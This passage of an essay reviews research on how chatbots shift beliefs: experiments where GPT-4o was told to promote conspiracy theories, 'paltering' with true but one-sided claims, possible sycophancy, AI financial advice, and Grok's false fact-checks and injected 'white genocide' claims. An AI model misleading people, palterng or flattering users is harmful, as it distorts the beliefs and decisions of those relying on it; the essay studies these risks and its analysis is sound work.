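An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, yet the models that could invent evidence were about as good at spreading them as at debunking them. Debunking still had a larger effect on some measures. With the first model, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points against it, while 7% of those who heard the case for one moved that far towards it. Arguments against a theory also had a much larger effect on the social media posts people said they would share.

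Telling GPT-4o to use accurate arguments cut its misleading effect by nearly two-thirds without significantly weakening its debunking. Part of this reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory it was told to promote, and often argued against it. Judging from the published averages, belief still rose by about 8 points when the model did argue for the theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead even without the instruction to be accurate. It usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points.

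An instruction to be accurate would probably help less in the minimum-wage dispute, because a model can argue for either side of the $20 question using only real findings, while few accurate arguments support a false conspiracy theory. Even in the experiment that required accuracy, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the theory by about 5 points. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", or misleading people with true statements. A model that presents only Clemens's estimates or only Reich's would mislead people in the same way.

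Corrections worked well in these experiments. After the first experiment, a second conversation rebutting the model's false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately, and the researchers knew which claims were false. A one-sided account of real studies may contain no false claims to rebut.

People who said they trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political identification had no reliable effect. A warning aimed at one party's supporters would therefore miss many of the people who are easiest to persuade.

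### What happens when nobody tells the model to persuade

Chatbots don't usually have instructions to change someone's mind. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals with the model as a "discussion partner", and the rest talked about travel. The 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens give their views before and after reading balanced materials, questioning experts and discussing the issues in small groups.

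About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings of the political proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though some of this is noise, because people often rate the same thing slightly differently the second time. After the policy conversations, but not the travel ones, average ratings tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls.

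Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' influence was broadly desirable. The result is encouraging, but a deliberative poll can't show whether a claim is true. The proposals also covered little economics. Over half were about how chatbots should behave, and only nine were about taxes or benefits. Less reassuringly, the conversations with models didn't narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, whereas the original polls had. The researchers suggest sycophancy may be the reason, but they didn't test this.

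The six models had very similar effects on people's views, even though participants rated them quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment. A user who switches to a more enjoyable chatbot may therefore not be influenced any differently. However, each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

Evidence about advice is useful because opinions don't always affect behaviour. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that requests for such advice are common. *AI Financial Advice* asked a representative sample of people to write prompts about spending and investing, then simulated the lifetime effects of following GPT-5.2's answers. The advice would lead people to build larger savings buffers, invest more widely in diversified share funds and hold fewer shares as they aged, as standard economic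 theory recommends.

The model also gave men and women different advice about shares. Two-thirds of the difference came from differences in their prompts, and the rest from gender labels. The simulation assumes that people follow the advice, so it can't show how many would, or whether they would understand the reasons for it. Someone could save more by following a chatbot's advice without learning any economics, and would then be just as dependent on its next answer.

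### "Hey @Grok, is this true?"

People on X, Elon Musk's social network, habitually ask xAI's Grok to check posts. According to an AFP report that Dawn published in June 2025, Grok identified old footage of Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase during a four-day conflict between India and Pakistan. The report says Grok also called an AI-generated video of a giant anaconda genuine, citing credible-sounding scientific expeditions, and many users then pointed to its answer as evidence that the video was real.

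These cases are well over a year old, so they don't show how often current versions of Grok make such mistakes. But the anaconda video illustrates the risk that people who never asked the question will treat a public verdict as evidence without knowing what the model based it on. This risk is smaller in private conversations.

Asking whether a post is true also invites a yes or no, which may be fine for an old video with a known source. For a post claiming that the $20 minimum wage eliminated thousands of jobs, a reply such as "Economists disagree; see Clemens and Reich" would be more accurate than "true" or "false" and almost as quick to read.

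In 2025 Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an "unauthorised modification". A single change to a widely used model can alter the answers given to everyone who relies on it, whereas a change in one newspaper's editorial line doesn't reach readers of other newspapers. A subtle change to how a model describes minimum-wage research would also be far harder to spot than Grok's claims about South Africa.

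### Should models give verdicts at all?

The first argument for giving verdicts is that they are useful. People ask because they have to vote, run a restaurant or decide what to believe, and a model that never indicates which side looks stronger leaves out the part they can't work out themselves. When the evidence is strong, leaving out the verdict also misleads them.

A model still influences people when it avoids a verdict. The models in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment changed people's views without any instruction to persuade them. A summary of positions can do this through the studies it includes, their order and the adjectives it uses to describe them. Readers can quote and dispute an explicit verdict more easily than these choices.

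The main argument against verdicts is that when very many people rely on the same one, their mistakes no longer cancel out. Suppose a million voters each adopt the verdict of an adviser who is right 70% of the time. If they rely on a thousand different advisers whose mistakes are unrelated, about 300,000 voters will be wrong on each question, but the majority will almost always be right. If they all rely on one model, each voter will still be right 70% of the time, but the majority will be wrong on 30% of questions.

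An individual voter's interest can conflict with the electorate's. A voter who would be right 55% of the time alone can improve their accuracy by deferring to a more accurate model. But a million independent voters with 55% accuracy would almost always produce the right majority, while if they all deferred to one model, the majority would be wrong whenever the model was. Real voters aren't independent because they share newspapers, parties and prejudices, so the loss from relying on one model would be smaller. Competing models would reduce that loss only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

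Control over these answers is also concentrated. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) states that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and made some changes where they didn't. Consultation can make the rules more acceptable, but it doesn't make the answers more diverse, because a single model still applies the rules for every user.

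The objection that a model could spread its mistakes to many users is weakest where the evidence is overwhelming, so a model should give a plain verdict in those cases. On a value question such as whether to raise the minimum wage, it should set out the trade-off and leave the choice to the user unless they ask for an opinion. The dispute over the $20 wage falls between these cases. A cautious estimate seems better than silence if the answer also names the best study on the other side and explains why its findings differ from the estimate. Some users would still adopt the estimate without reading further, but others would have the information they need to disagree with it, and their disagreement would keep the model's mistakes from being shared by everyone.
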